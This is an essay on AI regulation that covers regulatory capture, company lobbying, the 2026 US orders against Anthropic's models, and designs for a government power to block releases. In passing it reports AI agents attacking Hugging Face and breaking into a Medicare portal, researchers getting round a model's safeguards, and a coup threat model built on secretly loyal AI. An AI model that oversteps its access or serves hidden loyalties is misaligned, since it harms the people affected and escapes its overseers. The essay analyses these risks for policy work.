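Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often welcome regulation because a government can keep out competitors in ways that no company can. A few large companies may each have millions of dollars at stake in a rule and hire people to influence it, while each customer loses too little to take an interest. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column in The Alpena News, gives the example of US airlines. The Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between cities and what they could charge, and in 40 years it approved no new major airline.

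The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled airline routes and fares, while a separate agency regulated safety. When Congress deregulated routes and fares in 1978, it kept the safety regulator. Capture does the most damage when a regulator can limit the number of competitors, and an AI safety regulator does not need that power.

Safety rules can still keep competitors out by accident. David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's council on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture because they impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to an Axios article reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). If a yearly assessment costs $20 million, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04 percent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue would spend half.

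The usual reply is to exempt small companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested rules that apply only to developers whose yearly spending on research or computing power exceeds a threshold. The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties work this way. Such rules put the cost on incumbents and give start-ups a small advantage, but they leave a gap because people can download a smaller model and remove its safeguards.

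Exemptions do not give the government expertise. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* cites policy analyst Adam Thierer's observation that lawmakers who know little about AI ask leading AI companies for help, so the companies often write the rules themselves. Government testers also need the companies' help. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026, OpenAI sent experts to Washington to answer its questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to provide the government with staff and computing power for testing and research. This help makes the tests better, but an office that depends on a company's computers may hesitate to offend that company. Congress could reduce this dependence by giving the office its own computers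 and paying its experts enough to stay.

### Sincere and self-serving support

On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked Congress to consider mandatory risk assessments and audits, and a 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a new model to develop the next one. He also suggested letting the government block training or releases. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) remarked that the companies might simply want to block new competitors.

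A company can believe in a rule and also profit from it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle pointed out that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Max von Thun, European director of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, sees a similar mix of motives in AI. He says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that cheaper rivals threaten their business.

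A company's response to a specific rule is better evidence of its views on regulation than its speeches are. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023. But the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, says that within fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against a minor safety provision.

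Political donations are also evidence. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development" and spent millions on congressional races in 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) includes OpenAI's reply that the couple gave in a personal capacity, and cites a New York Times report that they later backed out of a pledge to give another $25 million.

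Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on 10 June that Anthropic had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Two days later, the government made Anthropic withdraw its own best models. The company disputed the decision but repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law. This is some evidence that it was sincere, because it is harder to keep supporting a power after becoming its target. However, a company that has just received an unpredictable order might want a law simply to make the next one more predictable.

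A company would show its sincerity most clearly by supporting a rule that burdens it more than its rivals. The wait that Amodei proposed might qualify, since it would most burden the companies whose models are most useful for developing new ones. But if every company had to wait, the leaders would also keep their lead. Congress can act without settling the question of motive, by asking how each rule would affect a new competitor and taking advice from people outside the leading companies. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, supports regulation on those terms and does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

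### Howard's case against licences

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) argued that licensing AI could be more dangerous than the AI itself. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research and teaching group fast.ai, was responding to proposals that developers should need permission to build the most powerful models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool, such as a computer or a pen, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safety will therefore, in his view, keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

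People inside the licensed companies would still have the full model. If AI became extremely powerful, they would have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the officials supervising them. Ambitious people would try to join those companies or the licensing board, and criminals would try to steal the models. Howard preferred to regulate dangerous uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and share models openly so that more people could help with defence.

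Events since 2023 have supported some of this argument. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model to the public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and to a small number of trusted organisations as Mythos 5, with fewer. This closely matches the division Howard described, although no licensing law required it. But the public has not fallen as far behind as he feared. Mozilla estimated in September, in a report cited by Tom's Hardware, that open-weight models were only just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. Governments had not adopted the licensing he opposed, so this gap does not show what licensing would have done.

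Howard's claim that developing a model cannot do harm, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, has held up less well. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests, before any customer had the model. Howard's confidence in openness also assumes that it helps defenders more than attackers. Bostrom puts that assumption in doubt with an example that imagines nuclear weapons were easy to make.

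### The summer of 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. The department relied on its power to control exports, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes this as the first known time the United States has used that power in this way.

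Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find weaknesses in software. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a weakness. Anthropic found that less capable models, including an open-weight one, could do the same. This account comes from a company defending its product. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem.

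On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to what the letter called "certain trusted partners" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these were more than 100 American companies and agencies. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the Amazon researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time, but also stops harmless requests for programming help more often.

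OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June. At the government's request, it first offered the model only to a small group of customers whose names it had shared with officials. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026) said it was unclear how officials decided who was eligible. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said this kind of access process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with officials and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

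The White House denied having approved anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to the June executive order, which rules out compulsory licences. Formally, OpenAI agreed to a request, whereas Anthropic had obeyed an order. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Readies GPT-5.6 Launch as White House Lifts Restriction Request* cites a Politico report that OpenAI had not planned to restrict the model until the White House asked. Such a request is hard to refuse two weeks after the government has forced a competitor's best models off the market.

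Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the practice a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who decided, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Ball noted at the top that the essay was not an official or unofficial view of OpenAI, which suggests he had some connection with a company that the restrictions affected.

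The official statements and news reports mostly support Ball's account. But the June order barred only foreigners, and Anthropic extended the shutdown to everyone. Ball also expected officials to refuse every general release until they had a safety standard, yet both companies' models were on general release about two weeks later. The companies secured those releases through private negotiations, which supports his complaint about missing rules.

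Without published rules, outsiders could not tell why the government had acted. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Ball as saying he could not tell whether the June order was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about security. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that a system without criteria or appeals lets officials choose which companies reach the market.

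Officials also had unusual influence over Anthropic because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove notes that open hostility from the administration could have hindered the sale. By the time its models returned, the company had promised the government earlier access to new models, along with staff and computing power for testing. These promises may well be good for safety, but no law had set their terms.

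Speed, however, was a strength of the government's conduct. Officials acted three days after the release, before anyone had shown that the model had caused harm. Ball himself considered the security concerns legitimate. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to unlock everything Mythos 5 could do, few people would have wanted them to wait for Congress.

### A company stronger than a state

A government too weak to stop an AI company would be dangerous as well. Amodei wants checks on both companies and governments, and his example of the East India Company shows how strong a private business can become. According to the historian William Dalrymple, the company had an army of about 200,000 men by 1803, roughly twice the size of Britain's. Parliament passed laws in 1773 and 1784 to supervise the company, but the company went on to conquer most of India, and the British government did not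 take over its territories until 1858.

An AI company could gain power without hiring an army. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that did their work might not refuse. The company's leaders could also make a system secretly loyal to themselves before selling it to the armed forces. The danger would be greatest if one company were far ahead of its rivals, because nobody else would have AI capable of detecting or resisting the attempt.

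Howard similarly warned that groups with full access to the best models "could become more powerful than any state". He wanted to prevent this by spreading access widely. Davidson and colleagues put more weight on setting rules for how AI may be used, checking for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent parties access to a company's capabilities.

The events of June 2026 suggest that the American government is still much stronger than any AI company. It sent Anthropic one letter, and the company switched off its best models the same evening. A smaller country has less power over an American company, and Australia's government took twelve weeks to learn that an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal. Even the United States cannot easily restrain a company if it does not know about the company's most capable model. This is a reason to require companies to disclose information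 about their internal models while the government can still enforce the requirement.

Officials could use the same models against their opponents, so a stronger government is not enough to make people safe. Ball thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a few powerful groups have the best AI, and he counts the federal government as one of those groups. The aim is to let officials stop a company without letting them take the technology for their own purposes or choose who may compete.

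### Rules for a power to block

Narrow legal grounds would have limited what officials could do in the Fable case. If the law had let them block a model only when it gave attackers a serious new ability, beyond what models already on the market could do, the government would have had to answer Anthropic's claim that weaker models could find the same flaws. If that claim was right, officials would have had no grounds for the order. A company's quarrel with the Pentagon would not have been grounds for action either.

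Published standards would tell companies what to expect. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic has begun to draft a way of scoring methods that get round a model's safeguards. It considers four things:

- how far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

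Anthropic says the method in the Amazon report would score very low on the first. The draft is useful, but it comes from companies that the standard would regulate, so officials and independent experts should be able to change it. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, written before the June order, Ball doubted that officials could yet write good standards themselves. He preferred private auditors under public oversight, as in accounting.

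Courts need to be able to review an emergency order before it ends. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so Anthropic would probably never have had a court hearing even under the FRONTIER Act, with its 45-day provisional orders. A judge could review an emergency order within a week, see any secret evidence in private, and decide whether officials had some factual basis for their claim. The order could stay in force during the review, so the company could not use the case to keep a dangerous model on sale.

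Having more than one overseer can also help, but the result depends on how many must agree. Suppose two overseers each wrongly block 20 percent of safe models and wrongly pass 20 percent of dangerous ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| Who can block a model | Safe models blocked | Dangerous models passed |
|---|---|---|
| Either overseer alone | 36% | 4% |
| Only both together | 4% | 36% |

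A sensible compromise is to let either overseer impose a short stop and require both to agree to a long one. This works only if they learn more about the model during the short stop and their mistakes are independent. The Commerce Department and the NSA both answer to the President, who could push them into the same mistake, so a judge would be a better second overseer than another federal agency.

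### Permissionless innovation and the cost of waiting

Adam Thierer made the best-known case against requiring approval in advance in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that people should be free to try a new technology unless someone can show that it would do serious harm, and that courts, competition and changing habits can deal with most problems as they appear. Nobody knows what a new technology will be good for, so a regulator who blocks it cannot know what society has lost. His main example is the internet, which American officials mostly left alone in the 1990s.

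Ball makes a similar point about safety. While Fable 5 was switched off, Anthropic could not learn from widespread use which of its safeguards were too strict. Delay also costs developers money, because they recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. If major models come out about every 110 days, the 19 days that Fable 5 was withdrawn were about a sixth of the time between releases.

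Thierer allowed an exception for threats of immediate, irreversible and catastrophic harm, so his principle leaves open whether frontier models pose such a threat. It is a good guide for a chatbot that plans holidays, because people can correct its mistakes, but a poor one for a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

### The A.I. Dilemma

Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) examines how much risk of extinction is worth accepting for faster growth. In its simplest version, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. Society can stop using it at any time and keep what it has gained. It should continue as long as

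g / δ > v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 today. Another year of AI therefore brings a gain worth 10 percent of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6 percent, so it is worth taking.

As in Aschenbrenner's model, v rises as people get richer. When v reaches 10, they should stop. How soon this happens depends on γ, which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls. An extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich when γ is 1, a quarter as much when γ is 2, and an eighth as much when γ is 3.

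| γ | Years before stopping | Consumption by then | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2% |

Economists commonly use values in this range, and the model does not determine which is right. Two people who agree about the dangers of AI could still disagree about whether to accept a 2 percent or a 33 percent chance of extinction, because they value extra wealth differently.

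Jones found that people should accept much more risk if AI also helps them live longer. In a simplified case, γ is 2 and society faces a single gamble on AI that would raise growth from 2 to 10 percent a year. If people discount the future by 1 percent a year and 1 percent of them die each year, they should accept a risk of up to about 5 percent. If AI would also halve the death rate, they should accept up to about 29 percent. Another healthy year does not lose value the way an extra car does for someone who already has three.

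These calculations concern giving up AI's benefits for good, whereas most overseers would only delay them. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could halve that number as soon as it arrived, a year's delay would result in about 30 million more deaths. Extinction would kill more than 8 billion people, so the delay would still save lives overall if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if future generations also counted, or if cures took decades to reach patients. A delay lowers the risk only if people use the time to learn or fix something.

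### Rivals abroad

A delay at home may also achieve less if companies abroad keep working. Many of the open-weight models that trail the American leaders by a little over four months are Chinese. Delaying American releases would reduce that lead less than pausing training. A rule that delayed each release by two months while training continued would cut the lead in publicly released models to about two months, and it would stay there. If the rule instead stopped training for two months before each new model, the lead would be almost gone after two models.

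Abrupt orders can help foreign rivals in other ways. Kahn reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus warned in June that the order against Anthropic would probably convince many Chinese-born researchers at American companies to return to China. Claims about foreign competition also need checking, because people have reasons to exaggerate them. Lancieri, in *AI regulation*, describes how countries and companies can use regulation to protect their interests in international competition.

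### Building capacity before using it

Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build the ability to regulate AI now but use stronger powers only if these become necessary, so that they can prepare for danger without slowing companies down much in the meantime. Governments would hire experts, collect reports from developers, protect employees who disclose dangers, learn to test models, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. The paper argues that the burden on companies would be negligible because taxpayers would bear most of the cost.

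The case for preparing now rests on the assumptions that AI may transform society within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows how best to govern it. Two further assumptions are that governments will eventually need to govern it and that competent institutions take a long time to build. Someone who expects much slower progress would see less reason to hurry, but preparation is cheap compared with the losses it might prevent. For example, a testing office might cost $200 million a year. If there were a 1-in-10 chance each year of an emergency in which a well-informed decision would save $20 billion, the office would be worth $2 billion a year on average, ten times its cost.

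In June 2026 the government had to act without this preparation. Ball reports that CAISI's new director, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job within days of being appointed. Much of CAISI's staff was reportedly under a stop-work order for most of that spring's crisis. A prepared office might have tested the Amazon researchers' method within a day or two and found that weaker models could do the same.

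The proposal does not fully answer Howard's worry about concentrated power. An office that knows every company's secrets could help a President pressure them, even if it never blocked a model. Officials may also abuse a power held in reserve or fail to use it, as Madison feared of an absolute veto. Congress could reduce both risks by deciding in advance what evidence would justify each stronger power and who could overrule the official using it. Such limits are easier to agree on before anyone knows which company the first order will affect.
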